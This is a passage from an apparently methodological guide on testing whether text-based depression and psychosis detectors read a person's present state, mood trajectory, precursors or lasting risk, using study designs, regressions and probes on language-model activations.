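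The definition should also pick out people who differ now in some other way from people at the same mood level. Perhaps those who are spiralling take longer to get over a small disappointment. To test something similar, Helmich and colleagues suggest repeatedly provoking brief emotional responses and timing how long people take to recover. If people with Ana's history recovered more slowly than steady people whose mood was also 5, we would have better reason to treat spiralling as a condition they are in.

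Ana could easily be unaware of the decline. She may know that she feels mediocre today without realising that her mood has dropped three weeks in a row. But failing to notice a decline is different from failing to notice depression. The operator would have evidence for telling her that her mood has been falling, but not that she is already depressed.

### Testing for level and slope

An operator can begin by changing the order of a user's messages. The operator should shuffle the earlier messages but keep the latest one last, since a detector that gives extra weight to the latest message could otherwise react to the shuffling even if it reads only level. It is also worth scoring each message separately. Two detectors with the same overall accuracy might then give these AUCs:

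| What the detector receives | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All messages in order | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Earlier messages shuffled, latest kept last | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Each message separately, with the scores averaged | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Latest message only | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Detector A works almost as well without the order of the messages, so it is probably not comparing earlier messages with later ones. Detector B loses most of its forecasting power without the order, as we would expect from a detector that tracks a trend across messages.

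Several things can spoil this test:

- A single message can describe a whole trajectory ("every week is worse than the last"). The operator should repeat the test without such remarks, and without dates.
- Replies make little sense out of order, so it is better to move whole conversations than single lines.
- Shuffled histories may look odd to the model for reasons unrelated to mood. Shuffling the messages of people whose mood was steady shows how much the scores change for that reason alone.
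- Shuffling removes both slope and autocorrelation. Reversing a history turns a fall into a rise but leaves the autocorrelation and variance as they were, which helps to separate slope from instability. It also changes which message comes last, so the operator has to allow for that.

The more direct test is to match people on level and compare those with different slopes. This requires mood ratings or interviews from the time of writing, because the operator can't use the detector's own score to decide who has the same mood. The shares of users flagged might be:

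| Mood today | Falling | Steady | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 10% |

Slope makes a much larger difference than level here, so this detector is mostly reading slope. To test whether it also reads instability, the operator can compare people who have the same average mood and slope but whose moods swing by different amounts.

The operator also has to decide what period "level" covers. Ana and Ben are both at 5 today, but over the last two ratings Ana averaged 5.5 and Ben 4.5. A study of depression should match people on the past two weeks as well as on today. A single rating is noisy, so several ratings from around the same day are better.

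A detector that still forecasts the outcome after people are matched on level may not be using slope. MIMS's *Changes in sleep, activity patterns hint at depression relapse* reports a 2026 activity-monitor study in which a weaker contrast between active and restful parts of the day was associated with relapse, even after the researchers adjusted for how depressed patients were at the time. The weaker contrast might have been a symptom that the depression score missed, or a sign of something that had not yet become depression.

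## Checking whether the detector reads a precursor that is not yet the state

Some signs come before a disorder without being the disorder. A detector that responds to these signs can forecast the disorder in people who are still well or who have a milder condition.

### Prodromes, precursors and at-risk states

The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Risks for Mental Disorders* (1994) defines a prodrome as the period of early signs before a disorder begins. The same signs are common in people who never develop the disorder, so nobody can identify a prodrome until the disorder has appeared. A precursor is one of the disorder's usual symptoms that appears before the full disorder but doesn't guarantee it. *Prodromes and precursors* (Eaton and colleagues, 1995) applies both terms to depression and panic disorder. Precursors are a narrower category than Kraemer's risk factors because they must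 be symptoms. Two weeks of sadness can be a precursor of depression, but a parent's death can only be a risk factor.

Yung and McGorry (1996), in *The prodromal phase of first-episode psychosis*, illustrate the idea with measles. A child has a cough and a runny nose for three or four days before the rash appears. On the first day, the cough could equally come from a cold. Once the rash appears, a doctor can call the cough a prodrome, but a similar cough that is never followed by a rash is not one.

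A detector advertised as finding "prodromal depression" may be unable to identify a prodrome while it is happening. Suppose two users are equally tired and sad in March, and only one becomes depressed by August. Only that user was in a prodrome, but there may have been no difference between the two in March for a detector to find.

Measles also has a more specific early sign, Koplik spots, which are small white spots inside the mouth that appear before the rash and are the form the rash takes there. It seems natural to say that a child with Koplik spots already has measles. A child whose cough comes from the measles virus also has measles already, although the doctor can't tell yet. So someone who calls a sign a "mere precursor" may mean that the illness has not begun, or only that the sign is too common to show that it has.

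Angina is chest pain that raises the risk of a heart attack, and both come from diseased arteries. A man with angina has heart disease now, but he is not having a heart attack. Yung, McGorry and their colleagues call such a sign a *state risk factor*, because the risk is higher while the person is in that state. A *trait risk factor*, such as a family history of psychosis, raises the risk whatever the person's current state of mind. They use *at-risk mental state* for people with signs such as mild or brief psychotic symptoms, because the term does not imply that psychosis will follow.

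An at-risk mental state usually doesn't develop into psychosis. According to *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program*, early studies found that 40–50% of people at high risk became psychotic, but a recent review puts the figure at 19–25% over two to three years, and recent large studies put it at 15–20%. Over similar periods, 20–30% of those who don't become psychotic stop meeting the criteria for high risk. A detector that picks up an at-risk mental state has therefore found something present that is not psychosis.

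### Sleep problems before depression

Eaton and colleagues used a US survey that interviewed adults twice, a year apart. People who had two or more weeks of sad mood had 7.0 times the odds of depression in the following year, and those with weight loss or gain had 3.0 times the odds. Their best-known result is that sleep problems "would identify 47% of the new cases" of major depression in the following year.

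That wording is easy to misread, because the 47% is an *attributable risk*. Eaton and colleagues define this as the largest share of cases that an intervention could prevent by completely eliminating the precursor. The usual formula is

attributable risk = p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

where p is the share of people with the precursor and R is how many times as likely they are to develop the disorder. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people sleep badly. Over the next year, 12 of them (4%) become depressed, as do 7 of the 700 who sleep well (1%). Then p is 0.3, R is 4, and the attributable risk is 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. But 12 of the 19 new cases, or 63%, slept badly beforehand, and 288 of the 300 bad sleepers did not become depressed. So a figure of 47% does not tell an operator how many future cases a detector of bad sleep would catch, or how many of its flags would be right. It is also the share of preventable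 cases only if bad sleep causes the depression.

It also does not show that the bad sleep came before anything resembling depression. The Institute of Medicine's published analyses of the same survey included people who already had some symptoms, but too few for a diagnosis, among those at risk of a first onset. A woman with bad sleep, low mood, tiredness and poor concentration at the first interview would have counted as not yet depressed. If she also lost her appetite during the year, she would have become a new case. Her bad sleep would have been a precursor by the survey's definition, but it was already part of a mental state very close to depression.

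The context matters more than the sleep itself. The diagnostic manual of the time counted insomnia nearly every day as one of the nine symptoms only if it was a change for the person and did not clearly come from a physical condition.

| What is happening | How to classify the bad sleep |
|---|---|
| A man with back pain wakes several times a night and otherwise feels well | At most a bodily precursor |
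| A woman wakes at four and worries about a deadline, but enjoys her days | Part of a present state of worry, which is not depression |
| A man has slept badly and felt low and tired for two weeks | One of three symptoms, too few for a diagnosis |
| A woman has slept badly for two weeks and has also lost her appetite, energy, concentration and interest in things | A symptom of present depression |

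The woman in the opening case mentioned only two of the symptoms, waking at four and being tired, which is too few for a diagnosis. A detector that responded only to these would have found possible precursors that she had already noticed.

### Speech before psychosis

Psychosis gives a clearer test, because researchers can recruit people with mild symptoms, confirm that none of them is psychotic, and then follow them. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) did this with 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had sought help. Each gave an interview of about an hour on the changes they had experienced and how these had affected them. Five became psychotic 3 to 16 months later.

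Software turned each transcript into three numbers:

- The lowest similarity in meaning between two consecutive phrases, which marks the most abrupt jump in the interview. The software represented each phrase as the average of its words' vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts) and compared neighbouring phrases.
- How often the person used words such as "that", "what" and "which", known as determiners, relative to phrase length.
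- The number of words in the longest phrase.

The researchers used three numbers per person as coordinates in three-dimensional space, then drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the 29 people who had not become psychotic. All five people who had become psychotic were outside it. The researchers report 100% accuracy, compared with 79% for the best classifier based on clinical ratings. The 79% is a weak comparison, because predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been right 85% of the time.

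The 100% accuracy is also hard to accept as a test result. Bedi and colleagues describe testing each person against a shape drawn without that person, but this method cannot give a perfect score. The shape is a solid with at least four corners, and each corner is a person who did not become psychotic. Leaving that person out shrinks the shape, so the person falls outside it and is predicted to become psychotic. At least 4 of the 29 people who did not become psychotic must therefore be misclassified, which limits accuracy to 88%. The 100% seems to describe the shape drawn around all 29, which is not a test on new cases.

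Five cases are also very few. A method that detects 60% of future cases on average would still detect all five about 8% of the time. Bedi and colleagues had no separate test sample and warn that their figure may be too high.

Later studies have had mixed results:

| Study | People at high risk | Speech | Result for later psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 34, of whom 5 became psychotic | Open interview, about an hour | 100% reported, no separate test sample |
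| Corcoran and colleagues | 93 at two sites | Included a storytelling game | 79% accuracy in test data |
| Rezaii and colleagues | 40, of whom 12 became psychotic | Clinical interview about symptoms | 90% accuracy in 10 people held out for testing |
| Tan and colleagues | 41, of whom 12 became psychotic | 45-second talk about oneself | No better than chance |

The second row is *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018), which extended the work to a new group of 59 young people. The 79% comes from a review, *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*. The 90% in *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* (Rezaii, Walker and Wolff, 2019) is nine people out of ten, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025) had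 the least speech to analyze in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, which may be why they found so little.

The studies also differ in which features predicted psychosis. Corcoran and colleagues again found that less coherent speech preceded psychosis, but Tan and colleagues found no difference in coherence. In Rezaii and colleagues' data, determiners were not a significant predictor, but speech that packed less meaning into each sentence and more talk about voices and sounds both predicted psychosis. The interview included questions about unusual experiences, so people who were already hearing faint voices had an obvious reason to mention them.

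*Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies and reports accuracies of 79% to 100% for predicting psychosis. Only three of the studies specifically tested this prediction, and they are the first three in the table. The review's search ended before Tan and colleagues' paper appeared.

### What the speech features had to do with current symptoms

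Bedi and colleagues also checked the three speech features against symptom ratings made at the start of the study. Across the full set of ratings they found no significant correlation. When they used just two totals, one for mild psychotic symptoms and one for negative symptoms (losses, such as speaking little or withdrawing from people), they found a correlation of 0.57, with a P value of 0.046. The method looks for the weighted sums of symptoms and speech features that correlate most strongly, which were:

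symptoms = 0.066 × psychotic total + negative total

speech = −0.68 × longest phrase − 0.02 × coherence − 0.54 × determiners

The correlation therefore comes almost entirely from negative symptoms, which were associated with shorter phrases and fewer determiners. Coherence, the feature closest to disordered thinking, contributed almost nothing to the correlation.

This is modest evidence that the speech features reflected something present at the interview. The evidence is weaker because the researchers did not choose the two totals in advance. Speaking little is also itself a negative symptom, so part of the result may just be that people who said little used short phrases. The result is not evidence that the software detected psychosis, because the study excluded anyone who had ever been psychotic. At best, the software detected a mild present state and forecast a more serious later one.

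Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that speech may reflect a person's capacity to improve more than whether psychosis is coming. In their study, people who later became psychotic spoke fewer words and hesitated more than people who later stopped being at high risk. But their speech did not differ clearly from that of people who stayed at high risk without becoming psychotic. Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

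None of this shows that the young people were unaware of their state. Bedi and colleagues' participants had sought help, and the interviewers asked them about changes they had noticed. A person might well not notice their sentences getting shorter, but they can miss that sign and still know about the state it accompanies.

### A test of "risk" against present symptoms

A study of "risk" can also be a test of a person's present state. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models transcripts of the first half hour of psychosis-risk interviews with 373 people. The models rated the severity and frequency of up to 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness or hearing things. The researchers used these ratings to decide whether each person met the criteria for high risk, and compared them with ratings by trained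 staff.

The best model agreed with the staff-based decision 80% of the time. It correctly classified 93% of the people who met the criteria and 58% of those who did not. This is good concurrent validity, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the models' ratings forecast psychosis. The interviews forecast it well in earlier work they cite, with an AUC of 0.85, so a model that reproduces the ratings may forecast it too. Even so, most flags would not precede psychosis. About 79 of every 100 people flagged were at high risk at the time. If 20% of those 79 became psychotic, about 16 of the 100 flags would have preceded psychosis.

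The models' errors also matter for anyone looking for unnoticed states. The researchers found that in about half of the 15 ratings that differed most from the staff's, the model had treated an ordinary reaction as a symptom, for example by scoring someone's worry about being bullied as suspiciousness.

The interviews given to the models were also designed to get people to describe their symptoms. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* reports that a model typically rated symptoms better from structured interviews than from open ones, and suggests this is partly because many ratings depend on what patients explicitly say. A person who has not noticed a symptom cannot tell the interviewer about it.

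### Early writing and dementia

The longest forecast of this kind comes from the Nun Study, which followed a group of Catholic sisters into old age. For *Linguistic Ability in Early Life and Cognitive Function and Alzheimer's Disease in Late Life*, Snowdon and colleagues (1996) measured idea density, roughly the number of separate ideas per ten words, in short autobiographies that 93 sisters had written at an average age of 22. About 58 years later, sisters whose early writing had low idea density tended to do worse on cognitive tests. Brain examinations of the 14 who had died by then confirmed Alzheimer's disease in all of those with low early idea density and none of those with high.

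One interpretation is that low idea density was a trait risk factor, reflecting a lifelong vulnerability. Some young women may have had less developed language or thinking skills for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's, and this may have left them less able to withstand the disease decades later. The other interpretation is that the disease had already begun to affect the brain in early adulthood, and low idea density in their writing was its first sign.

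One essay from each sister isn't enough to tell whether low idea density was a lasting trait or a sign of early disease. School essays from childhood and letters from middle age might help, because a lasting trait should already have been present in childhood and stayed fairly stable, while early disease should have caused a decline from an earlier level. The fourteen brains examined after death also don't show what was happening in them at age 22.

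Even if the sisters' writing reflected early disease, that doesn't suggest they had dementia when they wrote. Dementia is a loss of mental abilities serious enough to interfere with daily life. The disease that causes it can begin much earlier, just as arteries can be diseased for years before a heart attack. So a detector could find an early stage of a disease without finding the mental state that the disease later produces.

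Idea density does not predict every disorder. Rezaii and colleagues tested an automated version of it and found no clear difference between people who became psychotic and people who did not.

### If the disorder always follows

Someone could object to this distinction by arguing that if a sign were always followed by psychosis, we might as well say that a person with the sign already has the psychotic illness. Doctors would want to treat it at once, and waiting for hallucinations would seem as pointless as waiting for the rash in measles.

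No current detector is in this position. The Institute of Medicine knew of few or no signs that predict the onset of a mental disorder with certainty, and the figures for at-risk mental states are far below 100%. But the reply still needs an answer in principle, because better detectors might come closer.

A person can be certain to enter a state later without being in it now. A man whose brother died on Monday will get the news on Friday, and he will certainly grieve. On Wednesday he is cheerful, and nobody would call his cheerfulness unnoticed grief. The same is true when the cause is already inside the person. Someone who has just swallowed a sleeping pill that never fails is still awake.

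A person can already have a condition even if it isn't certain to cause later symptoms. A patient whose surgeon removes a small tumour before it causes any symptoms still had cancer. Koplik spots are part of measles because they come from the same infection as the rash that follows, and they would still be part of it if a new drug always prevented the rash.

Doctors can also mistake other spots for Koplik spots, or miss the real ones. So even if the rash always followed real Koplik spots, it would not always follow what doctors recorded as Koplik spots. Similarly, if only 30% of the people a detector flags fall ill, it may be responding to a weak precursor, or it may be detecting an early form of the illness but making many mistakes.

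### Graded or all-or-nothing

Depression and psychosis are much less clearly all-or-nothing than measles, which a child either has or doesn't. Some psychiatrists regard psychotic symptoms as different in kind from ordinary experience, while others see them as the far end of a range that includes fleeting suspicions and half-heard voices. On a third view, psychosis is like high blood pressure, where the cut-off is arbitrary at first but years of high pressure eventually change the blood vessels.

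If depression is graded, a user with four symptoms has nearly the same condition as a user with five. A detector that flags the first user has detected a milder degree of depression, and counting the flag simply as a false alarm would be misleading. If depression is all-or-nothing, the user with four symptoms may have something else, such as exhaustion, and the flag may be wrong. The earlier study of people stopping antidepressants, in which some increases in symptoms were sudden and more were gradual, suggests that depression may be graded in some people and all-or-nothing in others.

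The date a graded condition begins depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. The interview that Bedi and colleagues used can class someone as at risk, rather than psychotic, if they have had fully psychotic symptoms for several minutes a day, starting within the past three months. *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* (Morgan, Diederen and colleagues, 2021) counted psychosis as having begun once such symptoms had lasted more than a week. A woman who has heard voices for ten minutes a day for a month could therefore be at risk under one definition and psychotic under the other. If a detector flags her, researchers using the first definition might say it forecast psychosis, while those using the second might say it detected psychosis she already has.

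### When a precursor is an early form of the state

An operator who wants to call a precursor an early form of depression should define the precursor without referring to the later outcome, as with "spiralling". The precursor should also include some of the central features of depression, such as low mood or loss of interest, in a milder or briefer form. Bad sleep alone is a weak candidate because it has many other causes.

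There should also be evidence that the same process produces both the precursor and the full state. Following people closely can help show this. Mild low mood that deepens into depression without a break is better evidence than low mood that clears up, with depression beginning two months later after a bereavement. A shared response to the same treatments is also evidence, though one treatment can work on two different conditions.

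Finally, the operator should check what else the precursor leads to. In 2005, Häfner and colleagues found that the early prodrome of schizophrenia was indistinguishable from that of depression. Someone with those early signs may well be in a bad state, but the operator cannot tell from the signs alone whether it is early schizophrenia or early depression.

| Sign | Relation to what comes later | Best description on present evidence |
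|---|---|---|
| Koplik spots | The same infection and a version of the same rash | Early measles |
| Angina | The same artery disease, but no heart attack yet | Present heart disease that raises the risk of a heart attack |
| Mild psychotic symptoms | Similar experiences, though most people do not go on to psychosis | A milder present state, and perhaps early psychosis in some people |
| Short phrases and few determiners | Associated with negative symptoms, but with little evidence about the cause | A possible precursor of psychosis |
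| Bad sleep alone | One symptom of depression, with many other causes | A precursor of depression |
| Low idea density at 22 | Associated with dementia about six decades later | A risk factor that may or may not reflect early disease |

To apply these criteria, an operator needs a more detailed state label than "depressed" or "not depressed". The March interview should record each symptom, its severity and when it began. If it had recorded four symptoms in the woman, including low mood that she attributed to work, the operator could say that she already had several symptoms of depression and had misnamed one of them. If it had recorded only bad sleep and tiredness, the operator could say only that she had two common precursors.

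## Comparing present state and later outcome in observational data

An operator who interviewed users in March and followed them until August can compare the detector's scores with both the interview results and the later diagnoses. Checking which of the two the scores match better is not enough, because people who are depressed in March are more likely than others to receive a diagnosis by August. A detector that responds only to one will therefore also partly match the other.

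### The crossed design

Suppose the operator interviews a new group of 1,000 users, some of whom know they are depressed and some of whom don't:

| | Diagnosis by August | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed in March | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not depressed in March | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Suppose there are two detectors. A *state reader* flags 70% of the people who are depressed in March and 20% of everyone else, whatever happens to them later. An *outcome reader* flags 70% of the people who will receive a diagnosis and 20% of everyone else, whether or not they are depressed in March. The outcome reader's flags must depend on something already in the text, such as a risk factor, a trajectory or a precursor.

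In this group, the state reader flags 50 of the 100 people who later receive a diagnosis (50%) and 250 of the other 900 (28%). An operator with only the August records would think the state reader was a fair forecaster. The outcome reader flags 70 of the 200 depressed people (35%) and 180 of the other 800 (22.5%), so an operator with only the March interviews might think the outcome reader was a weak detector of depression.

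The two detectors come apart if the operator puts equal numbers of people in all four cells, say 100 in each:

| Number flagged out of 100 | Depressed, diagnosis | Depressed, no diagnosis | Not depressed, diagnosis | Not depressed, no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reader | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome reader | 70 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

The state reader now flags 45% of people with a later diagnosis and 45% of people without one, so it no longer forecasts the diagnosis. The outcome reader likewise flags 45% of depressed people and 45% of the rest, so it does not detect depression.

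The detectors give different results only in the two middle columns. A study that compares depressed patients who stay ill with healthy volunteers who stay well covers only the outer columns, where the detectors give identical results.

The operator could also calculate the four percentages in the original 1,000 users, without balancing. Balancing mainly ensures that the small cells contain enough people and that the 760 people with neither label do not dominate summary figures such as the AUC. But it also makes depression much more common in the sample than it really is. In the balanced sample, 78% of the people the state reader flags are depressed, compared with 47% in the original group. The operator should therefore use the original group to estimate how often a flag will be right in practice.

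Differences in severity can make it harder to tell whether a detector is picking up present depression or forecasting a later diagnosis. Depressed users who later receive a diagnosis were probably more severely depressed in March than those who recovered without one. A detector of present depression that works better in severe cases might therefore flag 85% of the first group and 55% of the second, and so look partly as if it were forecasting the diagnosis. The operator can check this by using the detailed interview record to compare people who had similar symptoms in March.

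### Adding a shared risk factor

Suppose 70% of the users who were depressed in March had lost a job in the past year, compared with 20% of the others, and these percentages were the same for people with and without a later diagnosis. A detector that flagged only job loss would then produce the same numbers as the state reader, even in the balanced sample.

To separate the two, the operator can add job loss to the design. This makes eight cells, with 50 people in each. Combining people with and without a later diagnosis gives:

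| Share flagged | Lost a job, depressed | Lost a job, not depressed | No job loss, depressed | No job loss, not depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-loss reader | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| State reader | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

Among people who have all lost a job, the job-loss reader can't tell who is depressed, but the state reader still can.

As with strata, this becomes impractical beyond two or three factors, and it doesn't protect against a risk factor that nobody recorded.

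### Predicting each label while controlling for the other

An operator who can't fill equal cells can use a pair of regressions instead:

log odds of diagnosis = a + b × score + c × depression in March

log odds of depression in March = a′ + b′ × score + c′ × diagnosis

The result favours present depression if b is close to zero and b′ is large. The reverse pattern favours something else that leads to a diagnosis. In the original 1,000 users, the odds of a diagnosis are 2.6 times as high for those the state reader flags as for those it doesn't. Among people with the same state in March, the odds are the same whether or not they are flagged.

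Errors in the state label can make the first regression misleading. Suppose the March interviewers miss 30% of depressed users and wrongly record depression in 5% of the rest. Among the people recorded as not depressed, the state reader would then flag 36% of those who later receive a diagnosis and 23% of those who don't. It would appear to forecast depression in people who were well, but 18 of the 56 people recorded as "not depressed, later diagnosis" were already depressed in March and the interviewers missed it.

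A larger study does not solve this problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the association between the two. When they controlled instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a spurious association remained in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. The false result becomes more likely as the sample grows, because even a small leftover association becomes statistically significant. With measures of good reliability (0.8), they calculate a false-positive rate of 9% in one scenario with 300 people and 25% in another with 30,000, even though the associations were weaker in the larger one. They recommend structural equation models, which include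 the measurement error explicitly. For the operator, this means having a second interviewer reassess some users to estimate how often the interviews are wrong.

The second regression has a different problem, because it controls for something that happens after March. Suppose now that job loss is unrelated to depression, and that 20% of depressed users and 20% of the others have lost a job. Among depressed users, 30% receive a diagnosis whether or not they have lost a job. Among the others, 24 of the 160 who have lost a job receive one, as do 16 of the 640 who haven't. The 100 people with a diagnosis then look like this:

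| | Lost a job | No job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed in March | 12 (20%) | 48 (80%) |
| Not depressed in March | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) |

A detector that flagged everyone who had *not* lost a job would flag 80% of the first row and 40% of the second. Among people with a diagnosis, it would seem to detect depression, even though job loss and depression are unrelated in the group as a whole. This happens because people who were well in March were diagnosed later for some other reason, often job loss. Balanced cells have the same problem because the operator chooses people partly by their outcome. The operator should also compare depressed and non-depressed users regardless of outcome, and control for job loss.

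Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, tried to predict which of 7,226 British children would report many depressive symptoms at 23. At 11, the children had written essays imagining their lives at 25. The best language model that saw only the essay reached an AUC of 0.670, while a control that used six facts from childhood reached 0.737. The six facts were sex, father's social class, a parent's psychiatric history, cognitive ability, and teachers' ratings of withdrawn and of hostile behaviour.

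Kua and colleagues then split each essay score into the part that the six facts could predict and the part they couldn't. The second part forecast later symptoms at close to chance, with AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. So the essay scores contained little information about later symptoms beyond what the six facts already provided.

We cannot tell from that alone whether the models used the children's present state, because the teachers' ratings partly describe it and the other facts mostly do not. But Kua and colleagues also trained two of the models to predict the children's characteristics at 11. Both identified sex with an AUC of 0.99 and low cognitive ability with 0.86, but withdrawn behaviour with only 0.68 to 0.69. The forecasts therefore probably relied more on the children's lasting characteristics than on their state at the time.

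### Accuracy at different lags

The operator can also plot accuracy against the *lag*, the time between the text and the label. This works best if the same interview supplies the label every time, and if some interviews take place before the text. The AUCs might be:

| What the detector responds to | Interview 6 months before the text | On the day | 3 months after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
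| Present depression | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| A lasting risk factor | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A precursor | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

If a model's accuracy is highest for depression measured on the day of writing, this suggests that it detects present depression. Equal accuracy at all times suggests that it detects a lasting risk factor, and a later peak suggests a precursor. Even a model that detects only present depression should predict later depression better than chance for months, because some episodes last that long and some people have repeated ones.

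A falling curve is weaker evidence than it looks, as a real one illustrates. Lynn, Goodman and colleagues (2018), in *CLPsych 2018 Shared Task*, asked research teams to use the same collection of essays to predict psychological health at five ages. The table gives correlations, adjusted for measurement error, for two simple models that Lynn and colleagues built for comparison:

| Age at which health was measured | Words in the essay at 11 | Sex and social class only |
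|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 33 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 42 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The words predict less well as the lag grows, at least up to age 42. We would expect this if they reflected a state that wore off, but the decline after 23 must have some other cause, such as a weaker link between sex and distress in middle age. From 23 onwards, sex and social class in childhood give almost the same figures as the words, and neither wears off. The word model may have been using little besides the child's sex, which the essays reveal almost perfectly. The words predict clearly better than sex and class only at age 11. This is some evidence that they reflect the child's state at the time, but the measure also changed, from teachers' ratings at 11 to the participants' own answers afterwards.

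A lag curve can also be misleading when researchers count backwards from an event. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studied when users first posted in a mental-health forum. One measure was the number of days between a user's last ordinary post and that first forum post. People who are about to post are active by definition, so their gap tends to be short whatever their state of mind. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without this measure. Researchers avoid the problem if they choose their time windows before they know the date of the event.

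Ahmed and colleagues also separated predicting who would post in a depression forum from predicting how soon. They measured accuracy with the C-index, roughly the chance that, of two users, the one who posts there sooner has the higher score. Among 6,337 ordinary users, activity measures such as the number of forums visited were better than words at predicting who would post (0.797 against 0.763). Among 5,023 users who all eventually posted, words predicted how soon with a C-index of 0.698, while the activity measures became unstable and uninformative. This fits the idea that words partly reflect something that changes as the event approaches, while activity reflects more lasting differences between people. However, the study did not label anyone's mental state, and someone who posts in a depression forum has usually noticed that something is wrong.

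### Separate probes tested on each other's labels

An operator who has both labels can train one probe to detect depression in March and another to forecast a diagnosis by August, using the same activations from the same people. The operator then tests each probe against both labels in new people. If the probe trained on diagnoses has learned to detect depression already present in March, it should do about as well on the March labels as the probe trained on them.

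The original 1,000 users also show what AUCs to expect:

| Probe | AUC for depression in March | AUC for diagnosis by August |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on depression | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Trained on diagnoses, responds only to depression | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Trained on diagnoses, responds only to other things that lead to a diagnosis | 0.56 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, the probe does better on the task it was not trained for. This can happen because many depressed users are never diagnosed, so even a probe that detected depression perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.72 for forecasting diagnosis. A probe that forecasts diagnosis with an AUC clearly above 0.72 must be using something besides whether people are depressed, such as severity or a risk factor.

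The probe trained on diagnoses may do worse on both labels simply because it has only 100 positive cases to learn from, while the other has 200. The operator should give both probes the same number of positive cases. Comparing the probes' weights instead can mislead, because many of the numbers in a model's activations rise and fall together, so two probes with quite different weights can give nearly the same scores. Neither comparison shows whether the model itself uses what the probes find.

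The closest real study, *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025), compares momentary states with lasting traits. It used 10,090 short essays by 120 US service workers, who wrote about how they were feeling up to three times a day in two-week periods and rated how pleasant and how energetic they felt. A second dataset had 1,837 essays in which 180 people responded to news articles, with ratings of empathy and distress.

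Soni and colleagues took the activations of several small language models, left the models unchanged, and fitted linear regressions to predict the ratings for a single essay, for a two-week period and for a person's overall average. They tested each regression on people it had not been trained on. These are the correlations for one model, RoBERTa, using the average of its activations over all the words:

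| Rating | Single essay | Two-week average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Empathy | 0.72 | Not measured | 0.59 |
| Distress | 0.63 | Not measured | 0.53 |

The activations evidently contain information about both passing feelings and lasting tendencies, and which is easier to predict depends on the feeling. But the columns are hard to compare. Averaging many essays and ratings cancels out chance variation, and that alone could explain the higher figures for average pleasantness. The single-essay figures are also ambiguous because they pool everyone's essays, so a regression could beat chance by using only differences in how cheerful people generally are, without detecting changes in any one person's feelings.

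It would help to apply the regression trained on people's averages to single essays. If its predictions rose and fell with each writer's good and bad days, it would be responding to passing feelings despite its training on averages. The study does not directly address later outcomes or states people don't notice, since the service workers were describing feelings they had noticed and rated at the time.

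### People who have recovered but are still at high risk

Someone who has recovered from depression can be well today and still much more likely than most people to become depressed again, like the people in remission in the restlessness study. This group is useful because the present state is absent while the risk remains:

| Share flagged | Depressed now | Recovered, at high risk | Never depressed |
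|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of present depression | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Detector of lasting risk | 70% | 70% | 20% |

*Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States* reports a comparison of this kind, using speech and language. The model distinguished patients in remission from healthy people with an AUC of 0.874, and currently depressed patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.805. It distinguished depressed patients from those in remission with an AUC of 0.760. Speech and language therefore carried some information about present mood, but much of what distinguished patients from healthy people was still present in remission. Someone who saw only the comparison between depressed patients and healthy people could easily have attributed the whole difference to depression.

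A recovered person may score high on the detector for reasons other than risk. Many people in remission still have a few symptoms, and many take medication that may affect how they speak or write. They may also mention their past illness. The operator should therefore interview them about current symptoms, compare people who take similar medication, and remove references to past episodes. Public posts can help the operator find recovered people. *RSDD-Time* (2018) labels Reddit users' statements about a depression diagnosis by when the diagnosis happened and whether the condition is still current. These statements are the users' own accounts and do not replace an interview.

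In *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth*, young people whose symptoms improved or cleared up used fewer words about the past. A detector that relied on such words would be more likely to track present depression than one that relied on features that stayed the same after recovery.

The operator can then compare people in the recovered group who later relapse with those who don't. If all of them were well when they wrote, a detector of present depression should give both groups similar scores, so a detector that forecasts the relapses must be using something other than present depression.

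### Following the same people over time

Comparing people with themselves removes any risk factor that stays the same. For every text, the operator calculates two differences:

score difference = today's score − this person's average score

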